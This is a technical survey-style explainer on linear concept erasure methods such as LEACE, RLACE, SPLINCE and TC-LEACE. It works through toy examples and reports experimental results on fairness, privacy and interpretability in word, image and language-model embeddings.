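Editing an embedding x to Px + c, where P is a matrix and c a fixed vector, changes its covariance v with the attribute to Pv. The edited embeddings are linearly guarded exactly when Pv = 0. If the attribute has two values, v is a single vector, and P has to remove only that direction. If it has k values, the group means differ along at most k − 1 directions, and P has to remove all of them.

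Mean projection satisfies this condition because v points along the difference between the group means. So does spectral attribute removal (SAL), which Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) developed independently in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. SAL computes the covariance between every embedding coordinate and every attribute label. A singular value decomposition of these covariances then finds the direction in embedding space that covaries most with the labels, the perpendicular direction that covaries next most, and so on. SAL projects out the first few. Belrose and colleagues show that SAL guarantees guardedness if it removes every direction with nonzero covariance, and that it is the same as mean projection for a two-valued attribute coded as one number.

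In GloVe word embeddings, however, Shao and colleagues had to remove two directions. Removing the first left a linear classifier's accuracy on gender unchanged, and removing the second lowered it to 50.2%. This is probably because their formula assumes that the embeddings have a mean of zero. If the mean is not zero and each gender has its own label column, the first direction mostly reflects what all the words have in common. The edit did little other harm to the embeddings, whose correlation with human similarity ratings on SimLex-999 rose slightly, from 0.37 to 0.39.

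### LEACE

Many matrices satisfy Pv = 0. Belrose and colleagues looked for the one that minimises the mean squared distance between the original and edited embeddings. Their solution, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − m)

where m is the mean of all embeddings. The matrix W whitens the data, Q projects onto the whitened covariance direction Wv (or onto all of these directions, if there are several), and W⁺ undoes the whitening. In short, LEACE whitens the embedding, isolates the part that covaries with the attribute, converts this part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it.

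Whitening makes the solution easy to find. Whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. For a two-valued attribute, one can rotate them so that only the first covaries with the attribute. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of the whitened ones, and its edited version must give the first a weight of zero. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated, the expected squared change is the sum of the squared changes in the weights, so the best choice is to leave the other weights unchanged. This argument applies to each original coordinate separately, so the same edit is optimal even if changes to some coordinates matter more than changes to others.

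For a two-valued attribute, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − m) / (w·v)] v, with w = S⁻¹v

where S is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The vector w is the normal of the least-squares classifier, and v has the direction of the mean difference. LEACE thus uses the classifier's normal to measure how much to subtract, and the mean difference as the direction in which to subtract it. A round of INLP uses a classifier's normal for both purposes, which leaves the group means unequal unless w and v are parallel. Mean projection uses the mean difference for both. This makes the means equal but usually moves the embeddings further than necessary.

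### The four-group example

In the toy version of Waterbirds, the attribute is the background, x2. Its covariance with the embedding is v = (0.6, 1), and the classifier's normal is w = (0, 1). LEACE therefore subtracts x2 times (0.6, 1):

r(x) = (x1 − 0.6·x2, 0)

Whitening moves a waterbird on water from (1, 1) to (0.79, 0.79) and turns v into the unit vector (0.32, 0.95). Removing the component along that vector leaves (0.47, −0.16), and undoing the whitening gives (0.4, 0).

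| Group | Share | After LEACE | Squared change | After orthogonal projection | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 40% | (0.4, 0) | 1.36 | (0.29, −0.18) | 1.88 |
| Landbird on land | 40% | (−0.4, 0) | 1.36 | (−0.29, 0.18) | 1.88 |
| Waterbird on land | 10% | (1.6, 0) | 1.36 | (1.18, −0.71) | 0.12 |
| Landbird on water | 10% | (−1.6, 0) | 1.36 | (−1.18, 0.71) | 0.12 |

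Pictures with a water background now have a mean first coordinate of 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, and so do pictures with a land background. Both methods make the group means equal. The mean squared change is 1.36 with LEACE and 1.53 with orthogonal projection. Orthogonal projection moves the rare groups much less than LEACE does, but it moves the common ones more.

The smallest edit here is an oblique projection rather than an orthogonal one. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on a given line or plane, but guardedness specifies only the direction that must be removed, so the line where the points land can vary. LEACE uses the first axis here, and the points move to it at a slant.

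An example from Belrose and colleagues shows the benefit more clearly. Let x1 and z be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let x2 = x1 + z. Only x2 is correlated with z, so the orthogonal projection sets x2 to zero, with a mean squared change of 2. This also deletes the x1 part of x2, even though x1 is still available in the first coordinate. The oblique projection instead replaces x2 with x1, which removes only z and gives a mean squared change of 1.

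An even smaller edit is possible if the attribute of every input is known at the time of the edit. EleutherAI, which developed LEACE, describes a version that shifts each group by a constant so that all the group means coincide. In the four-group example this gives the same result as LEACE, because the embedding reveals the background exactly. In general, though, the shift depends on the attribute's true value and can add information about it to the embedding. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, deep networks trained on data edited this way often extracted the attribute better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE computes its output from the embedding alone, so it can't add information about the attribute.

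### Above-chance guesses from guarded embeddings

After LEACE, the first coordinate in the four-group example is positive for every waterbird and negative for every landbird, so a classifier can still identify the bird perfectly. But guessing "water" whenever the coordinate is positive also gets the background right 80% of the time, even though the embeddings are linearly guarded.

This happens because a convex loss takes the size of errors into account. The guess is right for 80% of inputs, with a score of 0.4 in the correct direction, and wrong for the other 20%, with a score of 1.6 in the wrong direction. These balance exactly, since 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.2 × 1.6, so a probe trained with logistic loss would have a weight of zero. It would seem that no background information is left, but the embeddings would fail the original accuracy-based definition.

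*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) makes a similar point with a classifier that always gives the right answer a probability just above one half. It is always correct, but its loss is almost the same as a coin toss. Rankings can also reveal the attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even when group means are equal, a linear score can still be informative as measured by AUROC, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. In the four-group example, a water picture scores higher than a land picture 64% of the time, compared with 50% for an uninformative score.

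Haghighatkhah and colleagues measured erasure by the number of errors the best linear classifier must make, and found that a few outliers can make mean projection do badly on this measure. In the four-group example, the rare groups act as the outliers. They proposed projecting out the difference between Tukey medians instead. A Tukey median is a point so deep inside a group that any flat cut through it leaves many of the group's members on each side. They proved that, in the worst case, this method forces nearly as many errors as any single projection can guarantee. But Tukey medians take a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions, so they recommended mean projection in practice.

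### RLACE

Another way to erase an attribute is to search for the projection that a linear classifier handles worst. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022), this takes the form of a game:

minimise over θ, maximise over P: Σ loss(z, θ·Px)

"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" adjusts a classifier's weights θ to predict the attribute, and adjusts P, an orthogonal projection that removes k directions, to prevent this. With squared error, the exact solution is to remove the covariance direction, as mean projection does. The paper finds no formula for logistic loss. Searching directly for P is also difficult, because a weighted average of two projections is generally not a projection. The relaxed version, RLACE, therefore lets P be any weighted average of these projections and alternates small improvements to θ and P.

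On GloVe embeddings, removing one direction with RLACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to almost 50%. INLP did not reach this level after removing 20 directions, and removing up to ten principal components of the word pairs used by Bolukbasi and colleagues had no significant effect. RLACE reduced the WEAT effect size for the association between gender and mathematics versus arts from 1.57 to 0.80, and INLP reduced it to 1.10. Nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender with more than 90% accuracy.

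Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues also applied RLACE to the raw pixels of small greyscale photographs of faces, where its edits are visible. It added faint sunglasses to every face to stop a linear classifier from detecting glasses, and blurred the area around the mouth to hide smiles.

The table below shows their results for Bias in Bios, using BERT embeddings and a profession classifier retrained after each edit. The gap is again the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognises their true profession.

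| Edit | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |

RLACE reduced a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender to 53.5%, the same as always guessing the more common gender. It barely hurt profession prediction, but the gap between men and women shrank by only a quarter. When BERT had been further trained on the profession task, RLACE reduced the gap even less, from 0.123 to 0.117. Making gender unreadable to a linear probe evidently doesn't ensure that a classifier treats men and women alike.

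### LEACE on biographies

Belrose and colleagues repeated the Bias in Bios experiment with LEACE. Only LEACE reduced a logistic regression classifier to chance at predicting gender, though RLACE came close. LEACE also ran about a hundred times faster than RLACE because it requires no search.

| Profession classifier | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
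| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The second row apparently comes from the classifier trained on the original embeddings, since the paper reports refitting separately. For that classifier, the gap fell by more than half and accuracy fell by two points. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. But refitting the classifier undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap.

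They didn't test why this happened, but the definition of guardedness suggests an explanation. Guardedness means that every linear score has the same average over all men as over all women. But the gap is measured between men and women in the same profession, and it depends on which profession gets the highest score, not on average scores. In the four-group example, waterbirds score 0.4 on water and 1.6 on land after LEACE. A classifier with its cut-off at 1 would recognise every waterbird on land and none on water, even though the average score is the same for both backgrounds.

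Refitting adjusts the classifier's weights to whatever helps predict professions in the edited data. Leftover traces of gender help because many professions are mostly male or mostly female, but the original weights were not fitted to these traces. After refitting, the reduction is about 20%, from 0.198 to 0.158, similar to the 25% that RLACE achieved with a retrained classifier.

Refitting also cancels LEACE's advantage over simpler methods. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that if two projections remove the same directions, a refitted linear classifier makes the same predictions with either. The proof assumes a loss with a unique minimum and no penalty on large weights. In the four-group table, both methods keep only the number x1 − 0.6·x2 but place it differently, and a refitted classifier can adapt its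 weights to either position. LEACE's smaller edit matters when the software that uses the embeddings stays fixed, or when training penalises large weights. Holstege and colleagues use the freedom to choose the position in SPLINCE, a method that preserves the relationship between embedding and task label.

### Classifiers with more than two classes

A linear classifier with many classes can also recover an attribute indirectly. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell describe four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. The attribute is 1 in the upper-right and lower-left quadrants and 0 in the other two. If the clusters are the same size and placed symmetrically, both attribute groups have their mean at the origin, so the embeddings are linearly guarded. But a classifier with four classes can learn to predict the quadrant, which determines the attribute. This is possible because choosing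 the highest class score is not a linear operation, even though each score is linear in the embedding.

They tested this on Bias in Bios after erasing gender from BERT embeddings with RLACE. They trained a linear classifier to assign each biography one of several arbitrary labels, chosen so that a second classifier could predict gender from the label alone. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. This classifier was built to leak gender, and one trained to predict professions may leak much less. When they trained ordinary classifiers to distinguish two professions, their predictions contained little information about gender.

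They also prove that a two-class classifier can't leak a two-valued attribute, but the proof assumes a stronger form of guardedness that covers predictions made with a cut-off. The four-group example doesn't meet this condition, and there the output of a classifier that correctly names the bird also reveals the background 80% of the time.

### New data

LEACE's guarantee applies to the data used to compute the means and covariances in its formula, which in practice is a sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that guardedness is therefore not guaranteed on unseen data, where the group means will still differ slightly after the edit.

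In experiments by Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, linear classifiers did at most two percentage points better after RLACE than always guessing the more common gender. But when they deliberately trained a two-class classifier to reveal gender, it recovered some information on held-out biographies. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used LEACE to erase grammatical dependency labels from BERT, and a new probe was still right 14.3% of the time, compared with 11.4% for always guessing the most common label. Sampling error or the difference between loss and accuracy could explain this gap.

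### Removing parts of speech from BERT

LEACE can also replace INLP in tests of whether a network relies on a property. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT, one layer at a time, and measured how well the remaining layers could predict words. Their data had 18 tags, such as noun and verb. The mean embeddings for these tags differ along at most 17 directions, so LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, but a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

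The two methods also led to different results about where BERT uses part of speech. With LEACE, word prediction changed only mildly when the edit was at or before layer 8, and suffered most at layer 11. With INLP, the damage peaked at layer 6, but INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from losing part of speech. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, even though linear probes predict it best from earlier layers. The effect in early layers could also be small because later layers recompute part of speech from the surrounding words.

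Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also included LEACE when they compared INLP with mean projection on three grammatical properties. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any edit.

| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 14.6% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 73.0% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

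LEACE did less damage than mean projection in all three cases, as expected from a smaller edit, and the two hid the property from a probe about equally well. Removing the same number of random directions as LEACE left accuracy above 93%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then added the correct grammatical labels back to the edited vectors. This raised accuracy to about 97% after LEACE or mean projection, but only to 87% after INLP had removed the dependency labels, so INLP must have destroyed other information as well. They recommend trying mean projection first because it is simpler, and adding LEACE if the control tests show a problem.

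Later work still uses LEACE this way. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain a language model's predictions through concepts, includes it as the state-of-the-art erasure method. The benchmark measures a concept's effect by the change in predictions after erasure. *The Medium Is Not the Message* found that erasing a document's source or language from its embedding helps most when that attribute lies along the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

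### Scrubbing every layer

Linearly erasing an attribute from one layer doesn't stop later nonlinear layers from using it, and in a language model those layers can also use information from neighbouring words. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues therefore recommend passing linearly erased embeddings only to linear classifiers, such as a network's last layer.

Belrose and colleagues instead erased the attribute at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Each edit changes what the later layers receive, so the edits can't all be computed from the original network. They therefore fitted LEACE to the first layer's input, applied it, ran the edited vectors through that layer, and repeated the process for each later layer. INLP isn't practical for this because its damage would accumulate from layer to layer until the output was gibberish.

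They scrubbed part of speech from Meta's LLaMA models and EleutherAI's Pythia models, using about 4 million tokens to fit the edits and another 4 million to test them. The table shows how many bits per byte of text each model needed to predict the next token, so lower is better. The last column is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
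|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part of speech made every model much worse, while removing random directions had little effect. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part-of-speech information that is encoded linearly. SAL did more damage than LEACE in all seven models they tested, although both removed the same attribute. Using SAL alone would therefore have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech.

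The LEACE figures may be overestimates too. Three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than the predictor that ignores context and uses only word counts. Losing part of speech alone shouldn't do that much damage, so some of it probably comes from giving each layer inputs unlike any it received in training. The random control also matches only the number of directions removed. A few random directions out of thousands usually contain very little of the variation in a layer, whereas those for part of speech may contain much more.

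Applying LEACE repeatedly causes a further problem because its oblique projection can lengthen vectors, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the four-group example, LEACE lengthens the embeddings of the rare groups from 1.41 to 1.6. In early scrubbing experiments, vectors at some layers grew until the network's output was no longer a valid number. Belrose and colleagues solved this by mixing LEACE with SAL's orthogonal projection whenever LEACE would increase the total variance. Both projections reduce the embeddings' covariance with the attribute to zero, so any mixture of them does too, and the edited embeddings remain linearly guarded.

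## Erasing an attribute that is correlated with the task

When an attribute and a task label tend to occur together, erasing the attribute also weakens the label's signal in the embedding. In the four-group example, the embedding's covariance with the background is (0.6, 1) and its covariance with the bird is (1, 0.6), only 28 degrees apart. Removing the background vector by orthogonal projection shortens the bird vector from 1.17 to 0.55, while LEACE shortens it to 0.64.

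Nonlinear methods face the same difficulty. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) points out that if the information worth keeping reveals the attribute, no edit can perfectly both erase the attribute and preserve that information. But one can still choose which part of the task information to protect, or accept removing less information about the attribute.

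### Preserving the covariance with the task label

SPLINCE, which Holstege and colleagues called SPLICE in their first version, protects the task label explicitly. Let a be the embedding's covariance with the attribute and t its covariance with the task label. SPLINCE is the projection P that changes the embeddings least, in mean squared distance, while satisfying two constraints:

Pa = 0 and Pt = t

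The first is linear guardedness. For a task label with two values, t points along the difference between the class means, so the second constraint keeps the average waterbird and the average landbird where they were. The constraints contradict each other if a and t are parallel, and in that case SPLINCE doesn't exist. Otherwise the solution is

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

As in LEACE, W whitens the data and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The columns of U span everything perpendicular to the whitened a. The columns of V span the whitened t and everything perpendicular to both whitened vectors. The part of the formula between W⁺ and W moves each whitened point parallel to the whitened a until it lies in the space spanned by V.

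If the attribute and the task label both have two values, this reduces to

r(x) = x − [q·(x − m) / (q·a)] a, with q = S⁻¹(a − ct)

where m is the mean embedding, S is the covariance matrix, and c is the number that makes q·t zero. LEACE has the same form with q = S⁻¹a, the normal of the attribute classifier. SPLINCE subtracts a multiple of the task classifier's normal from this, so that the difference between an average waterbird and an average landbird no longer counts as background.

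In the four-group example, S⁻¹a = (0, 1) and S⁻¹t = (1, 0), which gives q = (−0.6, 1) and q·a = 0.64. For a waterbird on water, at (1, 1), q·x is 0.4, and the edit moves the point to

(1, 1) − 0.625 × (0.6, 1) = (0.625, 0.375)

which is 0.625 times (1, 0.6). All four groups land on the line through (1, 0.6). Waterbirds are at 0.625 on water and 2.5 on land, and landbirds are at −0.625 on land and −2.5 on water. The average waterbird is still at 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1 times (1, 0.6), whereas LEACE moves it to (0.64, 0). In return, the mean squared change rises from 1.36 with LEACE to 2.13.

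LEACE and SPLINCE give the same result only if a and t are perpendicular after whitening; being perpendicular in the original coordinates isn't enough.

### Why refitting cancels the difference

The kernel of a projection is the set of vectors it sends to zero, and its range is the set of vectors it can output. LEACE, SPLINCE and a full version of SAL have the same kernel, spanned by the embeddings' covariance with the attribute, and differ only in their range. By the theorem of Holstege and colleagues, a linear classifier refitted without a penalty on its weights therefore makes the same predictions whichever of the three is used.

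The theorem holds because an invertible linear map converts one set of edited embeddings into the other. In the example, each picture's SPLINCE coordinate is its LEACE coordinate divided by 0.64, and a classifier can compensate by multiplying its weight by 0.64. The kernel alone therefore determines how much linear information about the task is lost.

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) compared LEACE and SPLINCE, and their results fit the theorem. They edited Waterbirds embeddings from a pretrained image network and refitted the bird classifier. Worst-group accuracy fell from 56.5% to 13.7% with both methods. On biographies of surgeons and nurses from Bias in Bios, it fell from 78.8% to 59.5% with LEACE and 59.0% with SPLINCE.

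The strong correlation probably causes the collapse on Waterbirds. If 95% of each kind of bird appeared on its usual background in the four-group example, the correlation would be 0.9 and LEACE would put waterbirds on water at 0.1 and landbirds on land at −0.1. A little noise is enough to mix up these two groups. Pont and Garth raised the worst-group accuracy after erasure to about 74% by first training a small neural network to transform the embeddings so that erasing the background removes less information about the bird. This requires labels for both properties and is more complicated than a single projection.

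The choice of range matters if training penalises large weights. To produce the same scores in the four-group example, a classifier needs a squared weight of 1.36 after orthogonal projection, 1 after LEACE and 0.30 after SPLINCE. A penalty therefore suppresses the task signal least after SPLINCE. The range also matters if nobody refits the classifier, as is usual with a large language model, because the old weights are then applied to embeddings that the projection has moved.

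Holstege and colleagues tested both situations. They refitted penalised classifiers on biographies from Bias in Bios. They also edited the last-layer embeddings of language models without retraining, using tests such as WinoBias, which checks whether a model links pronouns to occupations by stereotype. SPLINCE did better than LEACE and SAL on both Bias in Bios and WinoBias.

### What remains among inputs with the same label

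SPLINCE changes how embeddings are arranged after erasure, but it still hides the attribute only on average over all inputs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* argues that this is often the wrong goal. Suppose a hospital shares image embeddings so that others can train a disease detector. Anyone who learns the diagnosis can guess other facts correlated with it, and no edit to the embeddings can prevent that. The paper calls this "imputation". It uses "conditional leakage" only for what the embeddings reveal about the attribute among inputs with the same task label.

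After LEACE, waterbirds in the four-group example have coordinate 0.4 on water and 1.6 on land, so someone who knows that a picture shows a waterbird can identify the background perfectly by checking whether the coordinate is above 1. Landbirds have coordinate −0.4 on land and −1.6 on water, so a cut-off at −1 also separates their backgrounds perfectly. Knowing the bird alone would give the right background only 80% of the time.

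The covariance with the background shows why. It splits into two parts:

(0.6, 1) = (0, 0.64) + (0.6, 0.36)

The first part is the covariance among pictures of the same bird. The second arises because pictures of water contain more waterbirds, and it points along (1, 0.6), the direction that separates the birds. LEACE makes the two parts cancel, leaving −0.384 and +0.384 on the first axis, but removes neither. The bird still moves the coordinate in the same direction as before, and the background now moves it the other way by just enough to equalise the averages.

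TC-LEACE, short for task-conditional LEACE, removes only the covariance within each label. In the example this gives

r(x) = (x1, 0.6·x1)

so all waterbirds land on (1, 0.6) and all landbirds on (−1, −0.6). The first coordinate is exactly ±1, and nothing distinguishes a waterbird on water from one on land.

| Edit | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (0.4, 0) | (1.6, 0) | 1.36 |
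| SPLINCE | (0.625, 0.375) | (2.5, 1.5) | 2.13 |
| TC-LEACE | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0.6) | 0.64 |

The covariance within one label can point in a different direction from the covariance within the other, so TC-LEACE removes up to two directions. Fitting the map requires both labels for every input, but it then works on new embeddings without labels.

### An impossibility result

TC-LEACE does not achieve linear guardedness. In the example, pictures of water now have an average first coordinate of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and pictures of land have an average of −0.6. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that a sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable.

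To see why, suppose that a linear score has the same average g₁ for waterbirds on either background, and the same average g₀ for landbirds on either background. Its average is then 0.8g₁ + 0.2g₀ over pictures of water and 0.2g₁ + 0.8g₀ over pictures of land. The difference is

0.6(g₁ − g₀)

Linear guardedness requires this to be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀, and the score no longer separates the birds on average. For any two-valued label and attribute, β replaces the factor 0.6, where β is the share of inputs with the attribute that have the label, minus the share of inputs without the attribute that have the label. If β is not zero, an embedding that is linearly guarded both overall and within each label keeps no linear signal for the task.

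The same conflict arises when the embedding must be fully statistically independent of the attribute, so that no predictor can do better than guessing. It also applies to SPLINCE, which keeps the task signal and enforces guardedness over all inputs, and to the embeddings that Pont and Garth disentangled before erasure, to the extent that these are guarded and remain linearly useful. When β is zero, the conflict disappears, but conditional leakage can still occur. For example, suppose the label and the attribute are two independent coin tosses, and the embedding records only whether they match. The embedding alone doesn't help predict the attribute, but the embedding and the label together determine it.

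The loss of accuracy from erasing over all inputs isn't spread evenly. In the four-group example, LEACE narrows the gap in score between a waterbird on water and a landbird on land, the common pair, from 2 to 0.8. It widens the gap between a waterbird on land and a landbird on water, the rare pair, from 2 to 3.2. A waterbird and a landbird on the same background stay 2 apart. If scores vary around these values with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the waterbird gets the higher score falls from 92% to 71% for the common pair and rises to 99% for the rare pair. Because 64% of waterbird-landbird pairs are common pairs and only 4% are rare pairs, the overall chance falls to 79%.

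### Auditing an erased embedding

The usual check on an erased embedding is to train a linear probe for the attribute and see whether it does better than chance. On the data used to fit LEACE, such a probe is at chance by construction, so passing the check means nothing. A second check compares an attack on the embeddings with what the task label reveals by itself. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* measures this with AUROC, the chance that a random input with the attribute outscores one without it. Someone who knows only the label can reach at most

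½ + |β|/2

which is 0.8 in the four-group example. If the embeddings add nothing to the label, no attack can exceed this ceiling. An attack that stays below it proves nothing, however. After LEACE, the linear score in the example reaches only 0.64, yet the background is perfectly readable among waterbirds. The paper recommends measuring AUROC separately among inputs with the same label and averaging the results.

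### Chest radiographs

The main test used 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task label was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The attribute was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition, so its presence reveals a patient's treatment history. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. This makes β about 0.77 and the ceiling 0.886. The researchers embedded the images with RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on other radiographs, and fitted the edits and the attacks on different patients.

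| AUROC | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Inferring a tube from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Inferring a tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attack only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

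LEACE would pass both standard checks here, since a probe on the fitting data performed exactly at chance and the attack without the diagnosis stayed below the ceiling. But among images with the same diagnosis, the attack reached 0.771. TC-LEACE leaked about as much by that measure and avoided 76% of LEACE's loss in linear detection. Someone who looked only at attacks without the diagnosis would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE leaked more.

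The loss occurred mostly among treated patients, as the theory predicts. Before editing, the linear classifier ranked an image of a collapsed lung with a tube above an image with neither finding about 95% of the time, partly because it used the tube as a clue. That rate fell to 61% after LEACE and 89% after TC-LEACE. Preserving the clue doesn't explain all of TC-LEACE's advantage, because it also did better than LEACE on pairs of images without a tube (0.854 against 0.808).

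Only a nonlinear attack could recover most of what remained after either edit, and neither method guards against such attacks. The linear attack was slightly stronger after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, probably because TC-LEACE had only about 100 images with a tube and no collapsed lung from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When the researchers fitted the edits on the same embeddings they attacked, the linear attack reached 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. So the small linear leak after LEACE isn't just estimation error.

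They also tested an older method that subtracts the average effect of the attribute from each image, using the image's true attribute. This was worse than no edit, raising a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube among images with the same diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the encoder. The average effect includes a part due to the diagnosis, so subtracting it leaves a new trace of the tube in every image.

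### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

To see how the effects depend on the strength of the correlation, the researchers needed more than one pair of labels from one hospital. They also chose pairs of attributes from CelebA, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and treated one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as sensitive. Eighty-five pairs had enough images in every group, with |β| between 0 and 0.684. The researchers embedded the images with CLIP and three other general-purpose encoders.

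After LEACE, the average AUROC among images with the same task label was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the encoder. Attackers kept 91.5 to 97.3% of their original advantage over chance, again mostly by using nonlinear attacks. With CLIP, a linear attack given the task label reached an average AUROC of 0.579, and 0.619 for the most strongly correlated third of the pairs.

On the medical images, TC-LEACE helped mainly where the labels were strongly correlated. In the most correlated third of the 85 label pairs, it removed about two-thirds of the loss that LEACE caused on pairs of images that differ in both labels. In the least correlated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, presumably because it removes a second direction for little benefit. Over all 85 label pairs, the improvement wasn't statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

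Someone deciding whether to erase an attribute can also estimate the loss from LEACE beforehand. The researchers predicted this part of a linear classifier's loss with an average error of about 0.003, using only the separation between task classes in the original embeddings and the value of β.

### Erasure without attribute labels

All these methods require an attribute label for every input in the fitting data, and organisations often lack these labels or may not lawfully collect them. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the labels with text that people write about themselves. Its method, H-SAL, embeds each person's profile and computes the covariance between the coordinates of the profile embedding and those of the embedding to be edited. It then projects out the directions with the largest covariance, as SAL does with attribute labels. An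 earlier method from the same line of work alternated between estimating each input's attribute and removing the corresponding directions.

The task was to predict whether a Stack Exchange answer had received a high score. The gap below is the difference between groups of authors in how often the classifier correctly identifies helpful and unhelpful answers. All figures are percentages averaged over three language models. H-SAL removed 50 directions.

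| Community and attribute | Gap before | Gap after SAL | Gap after H-SAL | Accuracy before | Accuracy after H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackOverflow, country | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4 | 65.1 |
| Mathematics, country | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| SuperUser, reputation | 8.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 71.1 | 70.1 |
| English, engagement | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| StackOverflow, gender | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 56.7 | 54.3 |

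H-SAL often reduced the gap as much as SAL did with the true labels, and sometimes more. The comparison is uneven because SAL removed only as many directions as the attribute's labels define. Removing 50 random directions reduced the country gap on StackOverflow only to 10.8. Guessing would be right half the time on this task, so the drop in accuracy from 61.0% to 57.1% on Mathematics erased about a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing. A classifier closer to guessing also has less room for a gap between groups.

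The profile must also reveal the attribute through the same features that appear in the answers, because two variables can each covary with a third without covarying with each other. If an answer's embedding depends separately on the author's country and on a profile unrelated to country, erasing the profile leaves the country in place. Shao and colleagues derive a lower bound for the favourable case, in which the same feature of the profile correlates with both the answer and the attribute. If both correlations are 0.9, the correlation between the answer and the attribute must be at least 0.62, but if both are 0.7, the bound is zero.

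H-SAL also has no way to preserve information that the task needs. A profile may mention a degree in linguistics, which is related to both the author's background and the quality of their answer on English usage. The method removes whatever the profile and the answer share, whether it reflects background or quality. Checking whether the gap has closed still requires attribute labels for at least some people.

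### Choosing a guarantee

For fairness, the choice depends on whether one trusts the task labels. Linear guardedness amounts to statistical parity, which compares average scores over all men and all women. Erasure within each label instead equalises average scores among people with the same true label. This corresponds to equalized odds, which allows predictions to differ between groups only as far as the true labels do. It also more closely matches the gap measured on Bias in Bios, which compares men and women in the same profession. In medicine, erasing sex or race over all patients would suppress real differences in how common a disease is. But if the labels are past hiring decisions that favoured men, erasure within labels preserves that preference, and guardedness over all applicants is the better target.

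Privacy depends on what a recipient learns beyond the task for which the data were shared. Conditional leakage measures this directly, while an average over the whole population mixes it with imputation. If imputation is also unacceptable, the only remedy is to withhold information about the task as well. Neither kind of linear guarantee is strong enough against a recipient who can train a neural network, so *Erasing the Wrong Thing* recommends access restrictions and data use agreements alongside the edit.

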